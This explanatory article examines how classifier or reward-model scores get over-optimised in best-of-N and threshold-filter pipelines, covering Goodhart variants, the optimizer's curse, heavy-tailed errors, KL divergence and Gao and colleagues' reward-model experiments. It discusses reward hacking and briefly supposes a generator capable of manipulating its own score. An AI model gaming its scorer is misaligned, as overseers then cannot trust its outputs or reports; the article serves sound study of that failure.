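# Over-optimisation of classifier scores in generate-and-filter pipelines

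## How a generate-and-filter pipeline works and where its score can mislead

A generate-and-filter pipeline is a way to get good outputs from an unreliable model. The model produces many candidates, an automatic scorer rates each one, and a rule keeps those with high ratings. Engineers use these pipelines to choose among a language model's answers, to clean training text for the next model, and to decide which computer-designed molecules a chemist should make. The rating is the weak point in all of these uses. It is a substitute for something that is impractical to measure on every candidate, and it can be wrong for the very candidates the rule keeps.

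A shop might answer customers' emails with a language model that drafts a hundred replies to each message. The model is the generator, and each draft is a candidate. Some months earlier, staff marked several thousand past replies as helpful or unhelpful, and engineers trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier scores each draft from 0 to 1, estimating the chance that a staff member would call it helpful. A selection rule then determines what to send based on the scores. Some pipelines have a fourth part, feedback, in which engineers train the generator on the drafts that were sent, or rewrite its instructions to get more like them, and run the pipeline again. Other pipelines replace the classifier with a reward model, which learns (usually from human comparisons) to score outputs by how much people would prefer them, or with a general language model instructed to grade them.

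The selection rule has two common forms. The first, a threshold filter, keeps every candidate whose score passes a fixed mark, say 0.9. The candidates that pass are the survivors, and the share that passes is the acceptance rate. This rate depends on the generator as well as the mark the designers choose. If a new model writes drafts that score better, more of them pass, and the same mark selects less strongly. Using one mark for all messages also affects which messages get an automated reply. Drafts about delivery dates pass easily, but those about a disputed guarantee hardly ever do, so customers with hard questions wait for a human.

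Best-of-N, also called rejection sampling or reranking, draws N candidate replies to a message and keeps the one with the highest score. It always returns exactly one reply, even when all N are bad. Either rule can be repeated over several rounds, with the replies kept in one round shaping the generator for the next. After a few rounds, the classifier may be scoring drafts unlike any that the staff marked.

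### Proxy score and true quality

The classifier's number is a proxy score, which the pipeline uses to select replies. The designers want true quality, and they need to measure it with something the selection did not use. For the shop, that might be a senior employee who reads the reply with the customer's order open, or whether the customer has to write again. The classifier predicts the staff's marks imperfectly, and the marks are also flawed, since a tired reader will mark a reply as helpful because it sounds helpful. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-N, OpenAI sets aside the flaws in human judgement and assumes access to the true objective. This simplifies the analysis, but the shop does not have that access.

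Designers trust a proxy because score and quality rise together on the drafts that the generator ordinarily writes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a "base policy", which here is the unfiltered generator. Under this definition, the score can still be very wrong on outputs that the base policy almost never produces, and strong selection favours rare outputs. They call it reward hacking when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's own. Over-optimisation is a wider term for any selection so strong that the proxy score still rises while true quality falls, even if the surviving drafts are still better than an unfiltered one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, add a milder case, in which extra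 optimisation is merely useless for the true goal.

Testing the classifier may not reveal any of this. Suppose it agrees with careful staff on 95 of every 100 drafts in a random test set. That figure is an average over everything the generator writes, but the selection rule discards nearly all of it. Suppose also that one draft in 200 promises a refund that the shop does not offer, in warm and confident language, and that the classifier scores these drafts above all others. In a test set of 1,000 drafts, they account for about five errors, or half a percentage point of accuracy, which is easy to overlook. But if a threshold filter keeps the top 1% of those drafts, about five of the ten it keeps are false promises. Best-of-N selects a false promise whenever the batch contains at least one, which happens in 2% of batches of four, 39% of batches of a hundred, and over 99% of batches of a thousand.

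Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general form of this. Rank all the drafts that the generator might write for a message by their scores, and let u be a draft's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random draft is equally likely to sit anywhere on that scale. The winner of best-of-N has the density N·u^(N−1), which piles up against 1 as N grows; at N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%. If Q(u) is the average true quality of drafts at position u, then the expected true quality of the winner is

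V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

A random test set weighs every part of Q alike, while best-of-100 depends almost entirely on its last few per cent. The formula also contains no scores, only positions. So if the engineers recalibrate the classifier until 0.9 really does mean nine chances in ten, best-of-N will go on picking the same drafts, provided the recalibration leaves their order alone. (A threshold filter with its mark at 0.9 would behave differently.)

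Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, address the same difficulty by splitting best-of-N into a generation phase and a selection phase. They consider problems where an answer is either right or wrong, such as the amount of a refund. If one draft in ten has the right amount, a batch of a hundred holds about ten right drafts and ninety wrong ones, and the pipeline succeeds only if the highest-scoring right draft outscores every wrong one. Whether two drafts do better than one depends only on whether a random right draft outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which an ordinary test of ranking accuracy measures well. With very many drafts, success depends on the extreme upper end of each group's scores, where a classifier can fail badly even if it ranks random pairs well.

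Improving the usual kind of validation does not close this gap, because it only checks how well the score describes unselected drafts. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a paper on AI tutoring, makes this point: "A checklist certifies a measure, not an objective."

### How to measure selection strength

Researchers use the KL divergence to compare the amount of selection in methods that sound equivalent, such as keeping the top 1% of outputs and taking the best of 100. It measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the generator's own. Selection makes each selected output more likely by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, measured in nats.

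A threshold filter with acceptance rate p removes the drafts that score below the threshold and leaves the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged, so every surviving draft becomes 1/p times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 1/p is the same for every surviving draft, so the average of these logarithms is −log p. Keeping 1% of drafts gives −log 0.01 = 4.61 nats.

For best-of-N, the density N·u^(N−1) is itself the factor by which selection raises or lowers the likelihood of a draft at position u. Its logarithm is log N + (N−1)·log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is

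log N − (N−1)/N.

Best-of-100 gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, about one nat less than the filter, because about 37% of hundred-draft batches (0.99^100) contain no draft from the top 1%. The threshold filter would keep nothing from those batches, whereas best-of-100 still sends the highest-scoring draft. Best-of-N would need about 271 drafts to match the filter's 4.61 nats.

| N | Best-of-N, in nats | Filter that keeps 1 in N, in nats |
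|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 11.00 |

Each tenfold increase in N adds at most 2.3 nats, which is why OpenAI describes best-of-N as suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

The best-of-N formula assumes that the generator hardly ever writes the same thing twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence, although much of the literature had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also show that if no single output has a probability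 above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For long replies, where even the most likely draft might have a probability of one in a million, that is 0.02 nats at N = 100. The error may be larger for replies to "Where is my parcel?" If the top-scoring draft is a stock sentence that the generator writes a fifth of the time, the true divergence levels off at log 5, or 1.61 nats, however many drafts the shop generates.

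More importantly, nats measure how far the distribution has moved, not in which direction. If the shop kept only drafts whose character count ended in 00, the filter would accept roughly 1% of them, which is worth about 4.6 nats, but it would do almost nothing to raise the score or help the customer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, such as best-of-N and reinforcement learning (which trains the generator itself to score higher). OpenAI describes this problem as "not all nats are equal". KL divergence is still useful for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method and with one classifier.

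### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The version people now quote is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too loose to explain much about what goes wrong in a pipeline, because several different things can go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four. In their basic model, which is effectively a threshold filter, a "regulator" who cannot observe the goal sets a minimum value for a metric and permits only the states of the world that meet it.

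Random error in the score is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the score is true quality plus a random error, a draft with a very high score probably has high quality and probably also has an error in its favour. Two of the shop's drafts may be equally helpful, but one opens with a phrase that was common in the replies staff marked as helpful, and it wins by 0.04. Across a hundred drafts, the winner usually has an error in its favour, so its score overstates its quality. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect when quality and error both follow normal distributions: the real share of the apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the two vary equally, half of the gain is real. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest, since in this simple model a higher score still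 means a better draft on average.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The past replies that staff marked ran from two sentences to two paragraphs, and within that range the longer ones tended to answer more of the question. The classifier learned this pattern, so if one of a thousand drafts runs to nine paragraphs, it gets the top score, even though no customer would finish it. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example, and report having seen the problem in practice. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways for this to happen. The classifier may have learned too simple a rule, such as a linear relationship when the true one is curved but looked straight over the range of the training data. Or the relationship may really change past some point. For example, if the classifier processes only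 the first 500 words of a draft, a false promise in word 600 can't affect the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply, often without warning.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Suppose that the employees who took the most care over their replies also tended to greet customers by name. The greeting then predicts helpfulness without contributing to it. Preferring drafts with a name does no harm as long as the shop only chooses among drafts in which greeting and care still go together. But if an engineer notices that high-scoring drafts greet the customer by name and instructs the generator always to do so, scores go up and the replies are no more helpful than before. On Manheim and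 Garrabrant's account, a pipeline that only selects cannot suffer from this variant, but one with feedback to the generator can. Gao and colleagues apply the label more loosely, to selection on any feature that correlates with quality through a common cause. The stricter usage seems more helpful here because it ties the failure to a particular part of the pipeline.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party exploits the score for its own goals. Suppose a contractor supplies the templates the generator works from and wants to sell extended warranties. The contractor finds out which phrases the classifier overrates and puts them only in the templates that mention the warranty. Those templates may be a small part of the collection, but they make up much of what passes the filter, so the shop is now selecting text that helps the contractor sell warranties. Manheim and Garrabrant add a version in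 which the regulator supplies the motive, the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. If the shop paid the contractor for every template that passed the filter, the contractor would have a reason to exploit the classifier even without warranties to sell. The other party could also be the generator itself, if it were capable enough to manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 study were too weak for that, but considered it entirely plausible that later systems would be capable of it, and therefore advised caution in extrapolating their results.

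## Why stronger selection can lower true quality

Regressional Goodhart resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates an item's value, and the highest bid usually comes from someone who estimated too high, so the winner tends to overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to best-of-N, where the highest-scoring of many drafts is probably one that the classifier has overrated.

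In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 from an option worth zero. The gap between estimate and true value is smaller when the true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to the paper's figures, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often.

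Suppose the quality of the shop's drafts follows a normal distribution, and each draft's score is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Call that standard deviation one unit. The highest of a hundred draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 units, so the winning draft scores about 3.55 units above the mean on average. Because quality and error vary equally, half of that advantage comes from quality, which makes the winning draft about 1.77 units better than the average draft.

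The overstatement grows with N, from 1.09 units for best-of-10 to 1.77 for best-of-100 and 2.29 for best-of-1,000. In this model the real gain always equals the overstatement, so more drafts still mean a better reply. But the error makes selection less efficient. A perfect judge would find a draft 2.51 units above average among the same 100, and the classifier needs about 3,000 drafts to do as well.

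An analyst can correct the estimates. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. For the shop, this means halving each score's distance from the average. The winner's score then matches its quality, but the ranking stays the same, so the shop sends the same draft. Correction improves selection only when some scores are noisier than others. If the classifier is less reliable on long drafts, for example, their scores should move further towards the average, and some long drafts will then rank below shorter ones.

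### When the highest-ranked drafts are bad

Stronger selection lowers true quality when the top-ranked drafts are worse than those just below them. Suppose 30% of drafts are good and 69% are bad, and the classifier correctly ranks the bad ones below the good ones. The remaining 1% falsely promise a refund, and the classifier ranks them above all the others.

Best-of-N sends a good draft if the batch contains no false promise and at least one good draft. The probability that none of the N drafts is a false promise is 0.99^N. Some of those batches consist entirely of ordinary bad drafts, which happens with probability 0.69^N. The chance of sending a good draft is therefore

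0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| N | Chance that best-of-N sends a good draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 120 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.05 |

Extra drafts help at first because they make the batch more likely to contain a good one. At N = 10, about 97% of batches already do, so there is little left to gain, while each additional draft still has a 1% chance of being a false promise. The winning score keeps rising as N grows, but from N = 120 onwards the shop would do better to send a draft at random.

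An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem, because the classifier misjudges only one bad draft in 70 and so ranks a random good draft above a random bad one 98.6% of the time.

A threshold filter fails in the same way, but at somewhat weaker selection. If it keeps the top 10% of drafts, 90% of those are good. If it keeps the top 2%, half are good. If it keeps the top 1%, none are, whereas best-of-100 still returns a good draft 37% of the time.

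The example makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every good draft outscores every ordinary bad draft. If their scores overlap, the early gains are smaller, but the chance of a good reply still cannot exceed 0.99^N, so it still falls eventually as N grows. The second assumption, that each draft has the same 1% chance of being a false promise, matters more. If the generator instead writes false promises only in answer to one message in 50, and half of its drafts for such a message are false promises, they still make up 1% of all drafts. But best-of-100 then fails on those messages and succeeds on nearly all the others, so about 98% of customers get a good reply. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

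### Expected quality by position in the ranking

The same calculation works for any relationship between score and quality, if Q(u) is again the average true quality of drafts at position u in the ranking. Gui and colleagues find the expected quality of the winner by following one draft in the batch. If it sits at position u, each of the other N − 1 drafts lies below it with probability u, so it wins with probability u^(N−1). Its contribution to the expected quality of the winner is therefore the integral of Q(u)·u^(N−1). All N drafts contribute equally, which gives

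V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

In the example, Q is 1 between positions 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 everywhere else, and the integral is 0.99^N − 0.69^N, as before.

Using u^(N−1) requires the drafts to be independent. If an engineer asks the model to make each draft different from the last, the drafts are no longer independent, and the formula's result can be too high or too low. The derivation also assumes that no two drafts have the same score. If ties occur and the pipeline breaks them at random, the formula still works if each tied draft is assigned the average quality of all drafts with that score. To cover many messages, one ranks the drafts separately for each message and averages the resulting Q curves.

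Best-of-N depends mainly on the top 1/N of the ranking, because drafts far below it rarely win and drafts from a much thinner slice at the very top rarely appear in the batch. Gui and colleagues express this as a bound. If two classifiers have the same Q except in the top share δ of the ranking, their results under best-of-N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of quality. An error confined to the top 1% can therefore lower quality by at most 9.6% of that range under best-of-10, but by up to 63% under best-of-100.

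A test with small batches therefore gives no assurance about large ones. If only one draft in 10,000 made a false promise, and the other bad drafts still ranked below the good ones, best-of-100 would send a good reply 99% of the time. A team that tested every N up to 100 would see almost nothing wrong. Yet from about N = 12,000 the pipeline would do worse than random choice. Gui and colleagues prove the general point that, however good the curve looks up to some N, another classifier exists whose curve is nearly the same up to that N but later falls back to average quality.

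### Why quality turns down only if Q does

The value of one more draft shows where a decline comes from. An extra draft changes the result only if it outscores the current best, and quality then changes by however much Q rises or falls between the two positions. The new draft jumps over position u if the current best lies below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one lies above it, which has probability 1 − u. Gui and colleagues add up the changes in Q, written dQ(u), with these probabilities as weights:

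V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

In the 30/69/1 example, Q rises by 1 at position 0.69 and falls by 1 at position 0.99, so adding one more draft to N drafts changes the chance of a good reply by 0.31 × 0.69^N − 0.01 × 0.99^N. The second draft raises that chance by 20 percentage points, the tenth raises it by 0.2 points, and the eleventh lowers it by about 0.1 points.

The weights are never negative, so if Q never falls as the score rises, each additional draft helps or does no harm, and best-of-N cannot over-optimise. This holds even if the classifier is very noisy. In the winner's-curse example, noise wastes much of the selection, but higher-ranked drafts are still better on average.

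Gui and colleagues extend this with a version of Descartes' rule of signs, which limits how many positive roots a polynomial can have. They show that V(N) has no more turning points than Q does. Best-of-N averages over neighbouring positions, so a dip in the middle of the ranking may not appear in V(N), and the averaging cannot create a new dip. If Q falls all the way to the top of the ranking, V(N) must eventually fall too, because almost all the weight moves to the top as N grows.

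If Q rises and then falls, V(N) has a single peak, so once an extra draft stops helping, no later one will help. The peak can be at N = 1, in which case any selection does harm. For example, if 40% of drafts were false promises, 30% were good and 30% were ordinary bad ones, drawing a second draft would lower the shop's chance of a good reply from 0.30 to 0.27.

Khalaf and colleagues claim a stronger theorem, that for any measure of true quality with a lower and an upper limit, quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. They conclude that quality can only improve throughout, improve and then decline ("reward hacking"), decline and then improve ("reward grokking"), or decline throughout. They also base a method for choosing N on the theorem.

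The theorem is false in that generality, as a small change to the 30/69/1 example shows. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is an excellent reply that the classifier ranks even above the false promises. The chance of selecting a good reply rises to 0.88 at N = 10 and falls to about 0.05 at N = 460. It then rises again, to 0.63 at N = 10,000, because larger batches are more likely to contain an excellent reply. This curve has two turning points, even though quality is always 0 or 1 and selection is ordinary best-of-N.

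The mistake is in how the proof counts V(N)'s changes of direction. The slope of V(N) is an average of Q(u)·(1/N + log u) over the winners. As u increases, this product changes sign at most once. Khalaf and colleagues then apply a theorem by Samuel Karlin, under which this kind of averaging cannot add sign changes. But the theorem applies only to a fixed function, and the product contains N, so it changes as selection gets stronger.

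Their conclusion does hold if Q itself has at most one turning point, by the bound that Gui and colleagues prove. A real classifier would need to be checked for this condition. Even if Q has at most one turning point for each type of message, its average across types may have more. Gui and colleagues give an example in which Q peaks early in the ranking for easy prompts and late for hard ones. In the modified example, a team that began its tests at N = 1,000 would see quality improve with every increase in N and might never discover that ten drafts work better than ten thousand.

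### Errors that are independent of quality

In the 30/69/1 example, the classifier overrates some bad drafts by assumption. Gui and colleagues also ask what kinds of random error would make Q fall near the top. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and assume that the error is independent of quality and that quality has lower and upper limits. A draft with an extremely high score may then be a good draft with a large error or a bad draft with a slightly larger one. The score is more trustworthy when the slightly larger error is much rarer than the large one.

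Let a good draft have quality 1 and a bad one quality 0. A draft with score s is either good with an error of s − 1 or bad with an error of s. If p is the probability density of the error, then the odds that the draft is good are the odds for a random draft multiplied by p(s − 1)/p(s). This ratio behaves differently for different error distributions:

- For a Gaussian (normal) error with standard deviation 1, it is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit.
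- For a Laplace error, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, it is the same for every score above 1. With a scale of 1 it equals e, or about 2.72.
- For a heavy-tailed error, such as one that follows Student's t-distribution, it approaches 1 at high scores. An error of 99 is then almost as rare as an error of 100, so a score of 100 contains hardly any information about quality.

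If 30% of all drafts are good, the chance that a draft with a given score is good is as follows.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 66% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 57% | 52% | 39% | 31% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded quality. Under Gaussian error, best-of-N keeps improving and approaches the best quality the generator can produce. Under Laplace error, it levels off between the average and the best. Under heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average of an unfiltered draft, so if selection ever helps, some finite N is best. They also show that Q never falls for every distribution of quality if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Gaussian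 and Laplace errors satisfy this condition.

These are limits, and they may apply only at very large N. With Gaussian error and drafts that are either good or bad, the chance of selecting a bad draft shrinks more slowly than any power of N, so the last improvements need enormous batches. With Student's t error, the best N depends heavily on the number of degrees of freedom, because fewer degrees mean heavier tails. When half of all drafts are good, the best N is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and about 23 for five. In simulations with 30 degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues saw no decline up to N = 512, though the theory implies one eventually.

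A more accurate classifier with the same kind of error only postpones the decline. In the simulations, quality was uniformly distributed and the error had 2.5 degrees of freedom. Raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32. It also reduced the loss between the best N and N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. Even if heavy-tailed errors are rare, quality still returns to the average at a large enough N. When a classifier usually makes Gaussian errors but occasionally makes a heavy-tailed one, the heavy-tailed errors account for nearly all the extreme scores.

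Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a threshold filter when quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates that pass returns to that of the unfiltered generator, although their scores grow without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because by far the most common way to pass a very high threshold is through one enormous error, and the size of that error carries no information about quality, since the two are independent.

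If quality has no upper limit, the tail of its distribution matters too. The result of Kwa and colleagues requires extreme quality to be much rarer than extreme error. If a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, as a few trades may make most of a fund's profit, an extreme score may well reflect extreme quality. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the tail of the error is light enough, as with Gaussian error, the average quality of survivors rises without limit as the pass mark goes up. Laplace error is light-tailed under their general definition, but this result needs a slightly stronger condition that excludes it. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and error is independent of quality and follows a Laplace distribution of scale 1, the average quality of survivors levels off at one standard deviation above the average for all candidates.

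Heavy-tailed error also undermines KL divergence as a safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores often penalise its KL divergence from the original model, measured in nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the score is t-distributed with three degrees of freedom, and the trained model produces outputs scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand attempts but otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 1.5, while its KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. If the high scores come from errors, average quality hardly changes. Such models exist mathematically, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would normally find them. They also prove that a small KL divergence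 does limit the gain in score when the score is light-tailed.

### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results for light-tailed error all assume that the error is independent of quality. Classifiers may well violate this assumption, because some bad drafts are unlike anything that staff marked, and the classifier's scores for those drafts are likely to be more erratic.

Suppose that a good draft's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a bad draft's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Both errors are Gaussian and average zero. A good draft needs an error of five standard deviations to score 6, but a bad draft needs only three. If 30% of drafts are good, the chance that a draft is good is 46% at a score of 2, 26% at 3, 7% at 4 and below 0.1% at 6. Best-of-N with a large enough N will therefore almost always pick a bad draft. This is much worse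 than under heavy-tailed error, where the expected quality of the selected draft returns to the average.

Gui and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian errors in general, the winner's quality approaches the quality level with the noisiest scores as N grows. If that level is below average, selection eventually does worse than random choice. The result requires one level to be noisier than all the others. If the best and worst drafts are equally noisy, the best ones win because they need a slightly smaller upward error to get the top score.

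In one simulation, noise decreased steadily as quality rose, and quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 with an average of 0. When the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, quality peaked when the winner was chosen from N = 4 drafts, and by N = 512 it had fallen by 1.94. That drop is larger than the 1.73 between the average and the best possible draft, so the winners were worse than randomly chosen drafts. With a correlation of 0.8, the classifier ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still declined after N = 32. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality did not decline up to N = 512, although the theorem guarantees that it will at some larger N.

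Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that unbiased, light-tailed error is enough for quality to keep rising with stronger selection. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and the classifier scores all others perfectly. At a pass mark of 6, about one candidate in a billion passes on quality alone, while about one in 800 is a mediocre candidate that passes through error. As the mark rises, the average quality of survivors tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better mediocre candidates need a smaller error to pass. Quality still stays bounded, as they argue, whereas with independent Gaussian error it would rise without limit.

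Dependence of this kind may explain why quality falls in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for inputs with extreme scores. The best input it found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have diverged from the original model by 13 nats, for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

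If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, since outputs that the reward model badly overrates may have features that people dislike. They consider it also possible that a better search would reveal heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues ran their experiments, had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

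## How far scores and quality diverge in generated answers

To plot true quality against selection strength, researchers need to measure how good the top-scoring answer is for each number of candidates, N, over enough prompts to average out the noise. Human judges are too expensive for that, so most experiments either use a larger reward model instead or use tasks such as arithmetic and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

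### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues took the first approach in 2022, over a wider range of N than any of the later experiments below. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human comparisons. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote replies to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same instruction, and the higher-scoring reply counted as better. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the winning reply's proxy and gold scores. Both scales start at zero for the unfiltered generator, and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

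The proxy score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose and then fell. A simple curve describes the gold score R:

R = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL.

Here KL is the divergence of best-of-N from the generator, in nats. The coefficient a is the rate of improvement at the start, and b determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data for each proxy. The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at

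d = a/(2b).

Its height there is a²/(4b), half of what it would have been if the improvement had continued at its initial rate. The gold score returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice as far as the peak and takes four times as many nats. (One chart in the paper labels the maximum gold score as a/(2b), but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

For an invented proxy with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the formula gives these values:

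| N | KL, in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.08 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | −0.10 |

The peak is broad. Any N from 10 to 100 gives more than 90% of the maximum gain, so a team need not find the exact optimum. But the best N is very sensitive to b. Halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the best N from 25 to about 22,000 and double the maximum gain to 0.90.

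Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had. They had less success predicting the proxy score, which rises roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it. The formula for the gold score must also fail eventually, because it falls without limit and there is a limit to how bad replies can get.

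### What the two coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to two of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. If the score were quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would rise almost in a straight line as d increased. In the winner's-curse example, the winner's real gain divided by d is 0.92 at N = 10, 0.93 at N = 100 and 0.94 at N = 1,000, so a would be about 0.93 and b about zero. The proxy score rises twice as fast as the gold score. Gao and colleagues interpret such a gap between the proxy's slope and a as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

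They attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. They argue partly by elimination, since independent normal error alone could not make the gold score fall. They also note that b shrinks steadily as the proxy gets larger, as one would expect if larger reward models score unfamiliar replies more accurately. But heavy-tailed errors, or errors that are larger for bad replies, can also bend the curve downwards, so the fit measures how strongly the curve bends but does not establish the cause.

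To test the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues held the generator and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. Larger proxies reached better gold scores. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so researchers can predict the peak for a proxy of a different size.

More training comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, with no change in the gold score. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655, so the small proxies had been limited by too little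 data rather than too little training. Larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons to improve clearly on chance, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results at OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the unfiltered replies were better and selection improved them less. The gold score still peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

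All of these results depend on the gold model, and one of the paper's examples shows that it can misjudge answers. The question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picks the usual answer, "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000 it picks a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it picks a sentence about potholes, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues say that scores for individual questions are much less regular than the averages. They also list the gap between the labels and what people really want as a source of over-optimisation that their experiment leaves out.

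### Maths problems and a trained verifier

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level maths problems with known answers, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For each new problem, the pipeline returned the solution with the highest estimate.

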